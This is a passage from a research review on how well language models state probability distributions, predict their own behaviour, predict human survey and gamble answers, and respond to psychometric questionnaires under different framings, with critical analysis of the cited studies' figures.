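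Models do better when they make several draws in one reply, because each draw can depend on the earlier ones. When Yang and Zhang asked for two draws, the first showed the usual switch near 50 per cent. When the requested rate of "1"s was just below 50 per cent, the first draw was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1", apparently compensating for the first. With ten draws per reply, Gemini's overall rate came close to the requested one, but the draws were too regular. At a requested rate of 15 per cent, ten independent draws would include exactly one "1" in about 35 per cent of replies. Most models gave exactly one far more often than that, while Qwen 3 gave none in 98.8 per cent of its replies.

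Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, examined the token probabilities behind such lists. They gave eight models, six of them released before 2025, a target distribution and asked for a list of hundreds of numbers drawn from it. One target was 70 per cent "2" and 10 per cent each for "1", "3" and "4". Another was nearly even over nine numbers. In four of the models, including Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3, the most likely number at each step generally had a probability above .9. Gu and colleagues call these D-models, for "deterministic". The other four, including GPT-4o and Mistral Small, had probabilities closer to the target at each step, and the paper calls them E-models, for "exploratory".

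The finished lists differed much less than the probabilities behind them:

| Average total variation between list and target | D-models | E-models |
|---|---|---|
| Four numbers, one at 70 per cent | .23 | .16 |
| Nine numbers, nearly even | .11 | .14 |

(Gu and colleagues report the average gap per number. The table converts their figures to total variation, because dividing by the number of options makes the nine-number task look easier than it was.) A D-model can therefore write a well-proportioned list without having probabilities that resemble the target. If it had to give one number in a fresh conversation, it would have no earlier numbers to balance. So a researcher who collects 100 answers in one conversation may measure a very different distribution from one who collects a single answer in each of 100 conversations.

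### What training can change

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, tried to train a model so that its draws matched the target distribution. Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. When they described a coin that lands heads 0.5 per cent of the time, the model gave "Heads" a probability of 67.8 per cent.

They report that, for five of six types of distribution, the small model still named the type and its parameters correctly for at least 90 per cent of the targets. This required little more than repeating the prompt, which specified both and usually listed the probabilities as well. When the model had to write out possible outcomes with their probabilities, its lists had a median total variation of .71 from the target, so they were as inaccurate as its draws.

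Arabi and colleagues first tried methods that leave the model unchanged. The best method used knowledge of the right answer to pick the ideal temperature for each target. It removed only 19 per cent of the error on types of distribution that the later training left out. They measured error as the total variation distance from the target, beyond what a perfect sampler would show with the same number of draws.

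They then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded replies more likely. The difficulty is that no single "Heads" is right or wrong, and only the mix of replies can be. An obvious solution is to draw a group of replies and give all of them one score for how well the group matches the target. But the training method, GRPO, rewards each reply by how far its score exceeds the group's average, so identical scores cancel out and the model learns nothing. Arabi and colleagues instead scored each reply by

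A = 2(q − p̂),

where q is the target probability of its outcome and p̂ is the share of the other replies with the same outcome. Suppose 43 of 64 replies are "Heads" and the target is .005. Each "Heads" scores 2(.005 − 42/63) ≈ −1.3, and each "Tails" scores 2(.995 − 20/63) ≈ +1.4. Training then shifts probability from "Heads" to "Tails", and the scores shrink as the mix approaches the target.

After about an hour of training on one graphics processor, the model's probability of "Heads" for the 0.5 per cent coin fell from .678 to .041, which is still eight times too high. For 27 training targets with few enough outcomes to compute the probabilities exactly, the median total variation fell from .37 to .09. On five types of distribution that were not in the training data, the error fell from .589 to .376. Scores on two general tests barely changed. Training the model directly on the target probabilities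 gave an error of .406 on the same five types, but lowered its score by 10 points on a knowledge test and 23 on a test of following instructions.

This closes the gap between statement and behaviour by moving the model's behaviour toward a number that somebody else has set. It doesn't make the model better at reporting how it behaves when no number is set.

### Describing one's own free answers

Before a model answers "Yes" or "No", it computes a probability for each word. When a researcher asks for percentages instead, the prompt is different and the model has to produce digits, so it needs some way to work out what those probabilities would have been. For longer answers, the model never computes the full distribution, and researchers can only estimate it by running the model many times.

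Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, asked whether a model can describe that wider distribution in words. In their example, a model is asked "What is the main city of France?" Ideally, it might put 75 per cent on Paris, explain why, and mention Toulouse or Marseille as alternatives, if those are the answers it would give over many runs. The researchers developed a metric called SelfReflect to score such descriptions.

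The metric tests whether a description is as informative as a collection of real answers. The researchers draw 50 answers from the model, then draw one more and hide a word in it. A second model guesses the hidden word twice, once after reading the description and once after reading the 50 answers. If the description is faithful, the two sets of guesses should be about the same. A description that mentions only Paris will lead to poor guesses when the hidden word is "Toulouse". The score is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of guesses, averaged over many answers and hidden words, so lower is better.

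Kirchhof and colleagues tested SelfReflect on summaries whose quality they already knew. It ranked a complete summary above one that left out some possibilities and details in 94.2 per cent of cases. A language model asked to judge the summaries directly did so in only 47.9 per cent. SelfReflect was less reliable at detecting whether a summary showed the weight of each possibility, ranking a summary with percentages above a bare list of the same answers joined by "or" in 83.5 per cent of cases.

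By this measure, even advanced reasoning models struggled to describe their own distributions. The descriptions were faithful when the researchers first sampled the models' answers and then had a model summarise them. So the models lacked information about their own answers, and the difficulty was not just in putting a distribution into words. An outside observer could get the same information by sampling.

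### The self-modeling benchmark

Zeng and colleagues ran the broadest test of untrained models. They define self-modeling as answering checkable questions about one's own behaviour. Their benchmark, published in August 2026, ranks 18 models on nine tasks. The prompts come from four collections: school mathematics problems, programming exercises, requests that may be harmful, and questions that invite social stereotypes. In many tasks, the model answers questions about an edit to the prompt, such as an added hint or warning.

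| What the model has to give | Form of reply | Highest possible skill |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an edit would change its answer | Yes or No | .50 |
| The probability that an edit would change its answer | 0 to 1 | .25 |
| Which of three edits would most likely change its answer | A, B or C | .67 |
| Which of three parts of the prompt affects its answer most | A, B or C | .67 |
| The probability that it will answer correctly | 0 to 1 | .25 |
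| The confidence it reported in an earlier answer | 0 to 1 | .25 |
| The probability that its reply has a feature, such as a loop in code | 0 to 1 | .25 |
| Its full reply | Text | 1 |
| An edit that would change its answer | Text | 1 |

Skill is the model's score minus that of a dummy predictor, averaged over the nine tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest skill, at +.147. Among the other open-weight models, Qwen3-8B reached +.108, Llama-3.3-70B reached +.056, and Llama-3.1-8B scored −.007, which is indistinguishable from zero. General capability did not determine the ranking, which also included proprietary models. Some small and medium-sized models showed more skill than several stronger ones at predicting whether an edit would change the answer.

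Zeng and colleagues compare the best result with a ceiling of +1, but their scoring rule makes that ceiling unreachable. The last column of the table follows from this rule, which scores a probability as one minus the squared error. A dummy that always gives the average therefore scores one minus the variance of the measured values. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most .25, so the dummy scores at least .75, and a perfect predictor can beat it by at most .25. Averaged over all nine tasks, the highest possible skill is about .54, and it is lower for any model whose behaviour is lopsided. DeepSeek-V3.1 thus achieved at least a quarter of what was possible for it, which is still modest.

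Much of that skill may have little to do with knowing probabilities. On the two tasks with text replies, the dummy scores zero, so a model's whole score counts as skill. A model that scored .5 on both and matched the dummy on the other seven would have an average skill of .11. Zeng and colleagues confirm that these two tasks contribute large positive amounts to the average. In one of the two, the model has to produce an edit that changes its own answer, and it could succeed with an edit that would change almost any model's answer.

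The ranking is also weak evidence about the accuracy of stated percentages, because the benchmark measures behaviour from one reply per prompt, so each measured rate of a change or a feature is either 0 or 1. This makes sense at a temperature of zero, where repeated replies should be nearly identical, and the researchers used zero where they could. But the Anthropic and OpenAI models run at a temperature of 1 when they reason. If such a model's code contained a loop in 70 per cent of replies and the model correctly stated this, the benchmark would compare its answer of 0.7 with a measured rate of 0 or 1. Zeng and colleagues tested whether the number of replies affects the results and found no clear effect, but they ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B, which had no measurable skill for the number of replies to affect.

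A tenth task, which the main ranking leaves out, comes closest to asking models for their revealed distributions. It requires access to token probabilities, so it covers only the seven open-weight models. Given a multiple-choice question, each model had to estimate the gap between the probabilities of its two most likely answers, or name the second most likely. Including this task lowered the average skill of all seven. If the ten-task figure is a plain average, as the paper's formula specifies, the drops imply skills between about −.02 and −.33 on this task, which means all seven models did worse than a dummy that gives the same reply every time.

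### How the predictions go wrong

Zeng and colleagues illustrate the errors with individual prompts, each sampled five or ten times. In the parentheses exercise described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a rate of .92 and the measured rate was .20, which gives a score of .48 under the benchmark's rule. A noncommittal guess of .5 would have scored .91. In its reasoning, the model mentioned the alternative, an ordinary comparison without `max()`, but treated it as rare. The size of the error is uncertain because the measured rate comes from only five completions. If the true rate were .5, about 19 per cent of such samples would still give a measured rate of .20 or less.

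In another case, a problem says that Grace weighs 125 pounds and Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and asks for their combined weight. The correct answer is 623. The edited version adds a note that Alex's recorded weight "in this dataset" is 497 pounds, one pound less than the correct figure. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 all predicted that the note would not change their answer, because they would rely on the stated relationship. GPT-5.5 then changed its answer to 622 in 9 of 10 replies, Gemini in all 10, and Opus in 3 of 10. The benchmark counts Opus's prediction as correct because most of its replies stayed the same, but a Yes-or-No question does not measure how often the answer changed.

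Opus also overestimated the effect of an instruction. A puzzle ended with a request for a smaller number than the calculation gives. When asked which part of the prompt mattered most, Opus chose this request and reasoned that it would push the answer below the correct 1 hour. But Opus had ignored the request in all five replies, and removing it changed nothing. Removing the requirement to answer in hours changed all five answers, mostly to 60.

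In each case the model sensibly described what a competent solver would do, or what an instruction ought to do, but behaved differently. The passers-by in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study similarly used a plausible theory to explain their choices. Zeng and colleagues also chose these cases to illustrate failure. The exact wording of the questions does not seem to explain low scores in general. When the researchers rephrased the questions or changed the reply format for six frontier models, the average score over five tasks stayed between .789 and .809.

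## How well do models predict how people answer?

Models have far more information about people than about themselves. Their training text contains opinion polls, reports of experiments and many arguments, but no record of how a new model will answer a question. In most tests, a model's stated distribution for a group, such as Republicans, is closer to the survey data than its simulated one. The two would match if the model's knowledge of the group shaped both equally. Part of the stated distribution's advantage, however, comes from scoring rules that favour vague answers.

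### Stated percentages and simulated answers

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the methods on five models of that time, using three collections of questions. The first has 100 questions on which groups such as Democrats and Republicans often disagree, taken from OpinionQA, a set of American survey questions. The second has the 100 questions that countries disagreed on most in GlobalOpinionQA, which draws on two international surveys. For the third, they asked 346 people how likely they were to read books from a set of 235, because they wanted to test tastes less related to politics.

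Each model expressed a group's answers by writing percentages, by writing 30 letters that each stood for one answer, or by choosing a single letter, in which case the researchers read the token probabilities. One version of the prompt only named the group, and another also gave the group's real answers to five other questions. The table shows the total variation from the survey data, averaged over both versions, so lower is better.

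| Model | Stated percentages | List of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | .226 | .325 | – |
| GPT-4 | .229 | .278 | .550 |
| Llama 3 70B | .244 | .328 | .495 |
| Claude Haiku | .254 | .309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | .291 | .318 | .455 |

A flat guess, which gives every option the same share, scored .363. All five models beat it when they stated percentages, but the token probabilities of GPT-4, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 were further from the survey data than the flat guess.

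They did so badly because the simulated answers were too concentrated. If a group splits 45/25/20/10 on a question and a model always gives the most common answer, its total variation from the group is .55, even though it has the leading answer right. A flat guess is only .20 away. When Meister and colleagues spread out GPT-4's probabilities by raising the temperature, which doesn't change their order, its score improved from .550 to .273. Most of GPT-4's error was therefore in the spread of its answers. Llama 3 improved only to .469, but this must be partly due to the choice of temperature, since a high enough temperature flattens any distribution and would have brought the score close to the flat guess's .363.

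The lists of 30 answers fell in between. Some of their error is noise, because even 30 draws from the real survey distribution would be .115 away from it on average. Lists also make a model look more accurate than it is, because later answers can balance earlier ones.

Kambhatla and colleagues collected separate replies to 92 questions on health, politics and values. They scored the match from 0 to 100 with a measure based on the Wasserstein distance. Their five main models, all from 2024, averaged 81.1 for stated percentages and 64.0 for separate replies when the prompt named the group. Each simulated distribution came from only five replies, which limits how well it can match any survey. For the human survey in the lying example, five draws from the right distribution would score about 84 on average. That is about 20 points above the models' average for separate replies, so the small sample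 can't explain the whole gap.

Naming the group made little difference to the scores. When the group wasn't named, the average score was 80.1 for stated percentages and 64.0 for separate replies. Most of the models' score came from knowing how people in general answer, rather than how particular groups do.

Meister and colleagues also asked crowd workers to estimate the percentages for the American opinion questions and the books. The workers' estimates were .250 away from the truth on average, compared with .204 for GPT-4's. The researchers did not find GPT-4's smaller error encouraging, because people are known to misjudge what members of the other party think, and nobody would base a social survey on participants' guesses about each other.

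Some of the models' errors were stereotypes, which adjusting the overall spread would not remove. When the prompt named only the group, the models gave the average Democrat a 13 per cent chance of being "very unlikely" to read a given book and a 25 per cent chance of being "very likely" to read it. The real figures were 33 and 12 per cent. Adding the group's answers about five other books to the prompt reduced these errors considerably.

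### The reward for a flat list

In *Speak vs. Know* (2026), Liu and colleagues examined where the advantage of stated percentages comes from. They compared predictions from three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and the more recent OLMo-3.1-32B, with World Values Survey answers from 66 countries and regions. When they told the models to represent a typical respondent from each country, the stated percentages scored between .843 and .875, where 1 is a perfect match, and the token probabilities scored between .765 and .804.

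The gap almost disappeared when the comparison used only the most common answer, with partial credit for near misses. The stated percentages then scored .765 to .809 and the token probabilities .748 to .813, and for Llama the token probabilities scored higher. The two methods had different top answers on about 37 per cent of the questions, but because their scores were so similar, neither is a clearly better guide to people's most common answer when they disagree.

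The methods differ in how evenly they spread answers across the options. Liu and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy, which is 0 when all answers fall on one option and 1 when they are evenly divided. (A 70/10/10/10 split has an entropy of .68.) The human answers averaged .77. In a version of the test that named no country, the models' stated percentages had an entropy of .83 to .87, and the token probabilities for their answers had an entropy of .17 to .51. Stated percentages score better because they overstated how divided people are, while token probabilities understated it by much more.

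The flatness of stated percentages also explains why Mongolia came second in the OLMo-based ranking mentioned earlier. The prompt for that ranking did not mention any country. OLMo wrote one list of percentages per question, and Liu and colleagues compared the same lists with the answers from all 66 places.

| Country | Flat guess | OLMo's stated percentages | Gain over the flat guess |
|---|---|---|---|
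| Mongolia | .863 | .888 | .025 |
| United States | .800 | .892 | .092 |
| Myanmar | .750 | .767 | .017 |

OLMo's percentages matched the Mongolian and American answers about equally well, but a flat guess would have scored .863 for Mongolia. OLMo's gain over the flat guess was almost four times as large for the United States as for Mongolia, and the difference was even larger for Qwen and Llama. A study that reports only the raw score therefore mixes up how much information a model has about a population with how divided that population is. Reporting the gain avoids much of this problem. Zeng and colleagues subtract a dummy predictor's score for the same reason.

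The same effect may have inflated a promising result from Kambhatla and colleagues. They used real survey data to train a regression that predicts the share of people who choose an option from the share the model gives it. After this correction, the separate replies scored 84.7, almost level with the stated percentages at 86.2, and one to ten real distributions were enough to train the regression. But the regression's only input is the model's share, not the option it belongs to. If the model's shares were uninformative, the regression would do best by giving each option about the same share. Some of the 20-point improvement may therefore come from flattening the distributions. The five models all ended up between 82.8 and 85.9, which is consistent with this explanation.

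### Forcing the two distributions to agree

Liu and colleagues have another objection to stated percentages. Suppose a model states that 35 per cent of a group would choose B and 30 per cent would choose A, but always answers A when told to represent the group. An evaluator who relies on the percentages will expect the wrong answer from the model. Their remedy is to mix the two distributions:

mixed = w × token probabilities + (1 − w) × stated percentages.

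They fit one weight, w, for each model and collection of questions. The fit keeps the mixture close to the stated percentages but penalizes it when its top answer differs from the top answer in the token probabilities. In the example, suppose the full stated list is 30/35/20/15 and the token probabilities are 95/5/0/0. With w = 0.4, the mixture is 56/23/12/9, so A now leads and the other options keep some of their share.

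Liu and colleagues tested the method on six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with the three collections that Meister and colleagues had used. On average, the stated percentages had the same top answer as the token probabilities on 71.6 per cent of questions, and the mixture did on 95.6 per cent. But the mixture was further from the human answers, with a total variation of 33.8 per cent compared with 28.8 per cent for the stated percentages. Liu and colleagues call this rise slight, but the flat guess in the earlier study had a total variation of 36.3 per cent on the same collections, so the mixture lost about two thirds of the stated percentages' advantage over the flat guess.

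The mixture's spread was almost exactly right, with an entropy of .73 compared with .75 for people, but it presumably put too much weight on the wrong options. The method describes the model's own answers better than the unmixed percentages do, which suits someone who plans to run simulated respondents at a temperature of zero, where only the top answer appears. The unmixed percentages were better for estimating public opinion.

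Liu and colleagues offer some evidence that the mixture makes country rankings more sensible. Mongolia dropped from second to tenth for OLMo, and by 11 places on average across the six models. They also gave each model two tests of everyday cultural knowledge about 11 of the countries. In 10 of the 12 comparisons, the model's scores correlated more strongly with how well the mixture matched each country than with how well the stated percentages did. With only 11 countries, each correlation is rough, and the 12 comparisons are not independent.

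### Newer models and models trained on behaviour

Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2024. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nine of its twelve tasks are scored on the whole distribution. In these tasks, the models predict people's moves in economic games, their answers to a personality questionnaire, or their age and personality scores, rather than stating percentages. In most of the tasks, a model predicts one person at a time from information such as their demographics or earlier answers, and the researchers pool the predictions into a simulated distribution.

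The models' predictions still varied less than people's answers. Huang and colleagues report that predictions from six leading general-purpose models had between 53 and 70 per cent of the standard deviation of the human data. Claude Opus 5 had the narrowest spread of the models compared, at 53 per cent, but the most accurate averages. Centaur-70B, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments, came much closer to the human spread, at 93 per cent. It ranked second of the 20 models on distributions but eighteenth at predicting individuals, while Claude Opus 4.6 ranked ninth on distributions and third on individuals.

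Huang and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models underestimate human diversity. The narrow spread is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because good predictions of individuals should vary less than the individuals do. If a model predicts the average for people with a given set of characteristics, then

variance of people's answers = variance of the predictions + average variance among people with the same characteristics.

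If age and gender account for a quarter of the variance in some trait, ideal predictions from them would have a quarter of the variance of the real scores, and so half the standard deviation. A spread of 53 per cent could therefore come from a model that represents accurately how much people differ but has too little information to predict each person's score. Wagner and Abend made the same point with their biased coin.

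This defence fails for one of the tasks, which has no individual to predict. The model receives only the rules of a game and has to reproduce the distribution of a population's opening moves. Claude Opus 5 was 26.7 away from the human distribution in Wasserstein distance. The closest model, at 16.3, was Socrates, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on social-science survey data. Even that distance was far above the 2.0 obtained by resampling the human data.

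Some Socrates models were trained to imitate recorded answers, and others to prefer one answer to another. When predicting questionnaire answers from demographics, the imitation-trained models were closer to the human distribution, with distances of .55 compared with .93 for the Llama-based models and .69 compared with 1.01 for the Qwen-based ones. This fits the idea that preference training concentrates a model's answers, but on several of the other tasks the preference-trained models were closer.

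Huang and colleagues then trained two general-purpose models on about 650,000 examples, most of them from the same kinds of games and surveys. Predictions of distributions improved by 46 to 63 per cent and individual predictions by 4 to 12 per cent. The training and test examples were separate but came from the same sources. The models may therefore have learned how people usually answer these questions, which would help much less with a new survey.

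### Acting on a stated belief

A simulation can also link people's characteristics to their answers incorrectly. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, studied this with the Trust Game. The first player receives $10 and decides how much to send a second player. The amount triples on the way, and the second player chooses how much to return. The researchers had three models from 2024 play the first player as 50 characters who differed in age, political views, personality and other characteristics. They also asked the models in advance how much people with each characteristic would send.

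They then checked whether, for example, the age groups that a model predicted would send the most actually did so when the model played them. The median rank correlation across nine characteristics was .83 for Gemma 2 27B, .50 for Llama 3.1 70B and zero for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are very rough. With only two groups to rank, such as citizens and non-citizens, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, and random guessing would give the right order half the time.

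The models' dollar estimates implied that openness to experience, a personality trait, would explain a large part of the variation in the amounts sent. In the games, it explained over 50 percentage points less of the variance for all three models. A researcher who used the estimates to preview the simulation would have expected much larger differences between characters than it produced.

Putting the model's stated beliefs into the role-playing prompt raised the median correlation between those beliefs and its simulated behavior from .50 to .80 for the larger Llama model and from .40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but lowered it from .40 to zero for Gemma. When Mannekote and colleagues supplied slightly altered beliefs instead, none of the models' simulations matched them well, and the correlations ranged from −.14 to .30. These comparisons include no human players, so when a model's statements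 and simulation differ, they don't show which is closer to how people behave.

### Expecting people to be rational

Stated percentages can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 9,831 choices between gambles from the choices13k dataset. A typical problem offers $5 for certain or a gamble on a larger sum. At least 15 people had answered each problem, five times each.

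The textbook rational choice is the option with the higher expected value, which is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. A 60 per cent chance of $10 has an expected value of $6, so someone who follows this rule picks it over a certain $5. Many people prefer the certain $5. Across the dataset, the share of people who chose an option correlated at only .48 with what the rule recommends.

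In three separate tasks, the researchers asked models from 2024 to predict what a person would choose, state what percentage of people would choose each option, or make the choice as if they were a participant. The table shows GPT-4-Turbo's results when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Correlation with people's choices | Correlation with the expected-value rule | Mean squared error against people |
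|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a person's choice | .64 | .93 | .160 |
| State percentages | .62 | .85 | .120 |
| Choose as a participant | .62 | .91 | .164 |

In all three tasks, the model followed the rule far more closely than people did. Its results differed little between predicting people and simulating them, so its errors here came mainly from an inaccurate representation of how people choose. Having the model state percentages reduced the error, at least partly because a percentage can take any value from 0 to 100, but did not improve the correlation with people's answers.

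Step-by-step reasoning strengthened the tendency. When GPT-4-Turbo predicted a person's choice without reasoning, its predictions had a correlation of .41 with the rule and .60 with people. With reasoning, the correlation with the rule rose to .93, but the correlation with people rose only to .64, and the squared error increased from .137 to .160. The researchers ran each problem only once with reasoning, because the models had given the same answer every time in a trial on 1,000 problems. The model therefore in effect predicted that everybody would choose the same option, although people were often divided. Without reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo seems to have made a different kind of error. A statistical model fitted to its replies suggested that it sometimes ignored the probabilities in the gambles.

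GPT-4-Turbo's predictions had a correlation of .64 with people's choices, whereas always choosing the higher expected value would have given .48. When the model departed from that rule, it must therefore often have done so in the same direction as people. The wording of the prompt may also have exaggerated the effect. It described the person as choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages a model to calculate expected values. When Liu, Geng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its predictions were less rational and closer to the human choices.

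More recent work suggests that reasoning still pushes models toward the rule when they choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering were consistently more rational on its benchmark. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), the gambling choices of a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model were highly deterministic and close to expected value, while people's choices varied more. These results are about the models' own choices, and a newer model could choose this way but still predict correctly that people won't.

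People, too, expect others to be more rational than they are. Liu, Geng and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Faro and Rottenstreich, in which people's predictions of others' gambles were closer to the expected-value rule than their own choices were. They also ran an experiment based on earlier work in which participants saw which set of sweets somebody had chosen and judged how much that person liked one of the sweets. Those participants had reasoned almost exactly as if the chooser were rational. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, ranked the same 47 choices in nearly the same order as the participants had, with a correlation of .97. The models may have learned from human writing how people expect one another to behave, which would make even their wrong predictions sound plausible to people.

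## How do answers change when the question is about people instead of the model?

Some language models reject the statement "Small setbacks can feel like disasters to me" when they fill in a questionnaire, but partly agree with it when told to answer as a typical person. This contrast shows that these models treat themselves and people as different subjects. The largest study of the contrast can't show whether either answer is right because, unlike the human studies of self-prediction, it has no record of behaviour to check the answers against.

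### Fifty models and three framings

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on 45 psychological questionnaires, with 1,411 items in total, on subjects such as personality, emotion and well-being. Each request contained one item and its response scale, and the model replied with a number.

Every model answered under three prompts. The neutral prompt told the model it was completing a psychometric questionnaire but did not specify the respondent. The human-simulation prompt told it to answer as an average human, not as an AI. The third prompt told it to answer as itself, using whatever in its own processing came closest to the experience in question.

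The team's later paper describes the neutral answers as the model answering as itself. But the neutral prompt could also elicit answers that imitate how people fill in the form. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, calls it a critical challenge to distinguish a model's own characteristics from its ability to act out a persona.

To compare the framings, Plisiecki and colleagues calculated a ratio for each item:

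variance ratio = variance of neutral answers / variance of human-simulation answers.

Both variances measure how much the 50 models' answers differ, so a ratio above 1 means their answers vary more under the neutral prompt. The ratio was 12.9 for the item "When I read, I tend to hear a voice in my 'mind's ear'". Compared with the neutral prompt, the typical variance across items was about 61 per cent lower when the models simulated a human and about 20 per cent higher under the third prompt.

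The team's explanation is that models share a picture of people but differ in how readily they attribute experiences to themselves. Another reason is that the prompt asks every model to describe the same average person. Fifty people describing the average person would presumably also agree more than fifty people describing themselves. Some of the items with the highest ratios have little to do with inner experience. For example, "Is persistent, works until the task is finished" has a ratio of 15.7.

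Plisiecki and colleagues tested whether general convergence could explain the whole pattern. If the human-simulation prompt shrank every variance by the same factor, it would not affect which items had the highest ratios. They repeatedly split the models at random into two halves and ranked the items by ratio in each half. The two rankings correlated at .575 on average, so disagreement reliably falls more on some items than on others.

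However, this reliability depends on the exact sentence. When the team repeated the exercise eight months later with the 41 models still available, the new ratios correlated with the old ones at .54 for identical items, about as high as the noise in single answers allows. The correlation was .39 for paraphrases and .11 for new statements on the same themes, so a high ratio for one sentence about inner speech is poor evidence about inner speech in general.

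The 50 models also differed in a consistent way across questionnaires. A single dimension, named after Pinocchio, accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance in their questionnaire scores. To help interpret this dimension, three psychology students rated 300 of the items without having seen the models' answers. Models at the high end agreed more with items about inner life and less with items that make the respondent look good. In a regression using six ratings, social desirability had a larger coefficient in absolute value (−.41) than inner-life content (.23). Together, the six ratings explained only 22.1 per cent of the variation in how items related to the dimension, so its meaning remains partly unclear.

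### Distress and warmth

Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these answers in *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* and concluded that the Pinocchio dimension combines two other dimensions. They built a 24-statement scale for each of those two.

Scale A, called the distress scale here, covers emotions that get out of control, bodily tension and self-criticism. It also includes admissions of laziness and the statement "Gaining power is one of my ambitions". Scale B, the warmth scale, covers pleasure, affection, imagination, inner speech and meaning, with statements such as "Even little things can make me happy". A model's score on each scale is its average agreement, from 0 to 1. Four statements on each scale count in reverse, so agreeing with a statement like "Even when no one would find out, I still follow the rules" lowers the distress score.

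According to the theory, two effects of post-training produce the two dimensions. In "persona installation", the model learns to describe itself as warm, absorbed and purposeful. In "attribution gating", it learns not to claim experiences or motives that seem unsafe in an assistant, although it still attributes them to people.

To check that the scales measure more than reactions to particular sentences, the team wrote three versions of the questionnaire with no text in common. Across the 41 models, scores on the same scale correlated at .84 between versions, compared with .27 for scores on different scales. Scores on the original wording correlated at .93 with those from eight months earlier. The scales are therefore far more stable than the item ratios.

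The models most reluctant to claim distress showed the largest difference between framings:

| Models | Agreement under the neutral prompt | Agreement as a typical person |
|---|---|---|
| Original data: 12 lowest of 50 | .07 | .41 |
| Original data: 12 highest of 50 | .54 | .55 |
| Repeat: lowest quarter of 41 | .19 | .47 |
| Repeat: highest quarter of 41 | .54 | .58 |

On a seven-point scale, .19 corresponds to an average answer of about 2.1 and .47 to about 3.8. GPT-5.4-Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had some of the lowest distress scores, at .09 each, while Grok 4.20 scored .59. Models from the same developer could score very differently, as Gemini 2.5 Pro (.09) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (.53) did.

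The reluctant models can evidently produce claims of distress, so something other than inability explains their low scores, possibly the prompt's wording. When the prompt explicitly said "as yourself", the 41 models' distress scores correlated at only .60 with their neutral scores, and their warmth scores at .43. Whether one model seems more reluctant than another therefore depends on how the prompt is worded.

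Part of the difference between the two groups remained when the questions were about people instead of the model. In the repeat, the lowest and highest quarters were .35 apart under the neutral prompt and .11 apart under the typical-person prompt. A tendency to agree with statements, whatever they are about, would leave a difference like this.

### Does post-training suppress claims of distress?

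To separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining, Plisiecki and colleagues gave the final questionnaire to 206 open-weight models from 11 organisations. The sample included 67 pairs, each with the same model before and after post-training. They used only the neutral and human-simulation prompts.

The warmth score rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, by .20 on average, and the mean change was positive in all 11 organisations. The change in the distress score was small and inconsistent. It averaged +.04, with individual shifts from −.39 to +.41. The medians for the wider sample, which includes unpaired models, show the same pattern:

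| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth score | .47 | .66 |
| Distress score | .43 | .48 |
| Self/human gap | .08 | .04 |

The self/human gap is how much more a model agrees with the distress statements when simulating a person than under the neutral prompt, excluding the reversed statements. The typical post-trained model had a slightly higher distress score and a smaller gap, which is the opposite of what should happen if post-training generally suppressed first-person claims of distress.

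Base models already had a mean gap of +.09, which post-training can't explain. They may have learned from human writing that people describe themselves as less troubled than others. The human-simulation prompt is also much longer than the neutral one and differs in other ways besides its subject, which could shift a text predictor's answers.

A breakdown of the distress scale is another reason to doubt general suppression. After post-training, models agreed more with every group of distress statements, by .09 to .20. The score on the reversed statements fell by .22, which means models also agreed more that they stay calm and follow rules. A stronger tendency to say yes would increase agreement with both kinds of statements, whereas suppression would increase it only for the calm ones.

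The tendency to agree with statements may also explain some of the rise in warmth, since 20 of the 24 warmth statements count agreement as warmth. The researchers built an index of this tendency from two pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I am feeling anxious" and "I am feeling relaxed". Changes in the index correlated at .56 and .51 with changes in the two scores. After adjusting for the index, changes in distress and warmth were almost uncorrelated (−.03). This supports treating them as separate dimensions, although an index based on four statements is crude.

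The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is also limited because differences within pairs combine the effects of training and format. Base models do not follow chat formatting, so the researchers gave them a plain prompt and forced them to output a number on the scale. Post-trained models received the prompt in their usual chat format and could refuse. Refusals also affected which models were in the sample. The researchers could not score 23 models, all post-trained, because too many of their answers were missing or unusable.

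The theory involves only selective suppression. Its main support is that the number of parameters correlated negatively with the distress score among post-trained models (−.42) but had almost no correlation with it among base models (+.11). Larger models also scored lower in 11 of 14 groups of post-trained models from the same series and generation, so the pattern is not just a difference between older and newer models. After adjustment for refusals and the tendency to agree, the score still fell by about .06 for each tenfold increase in parameters.

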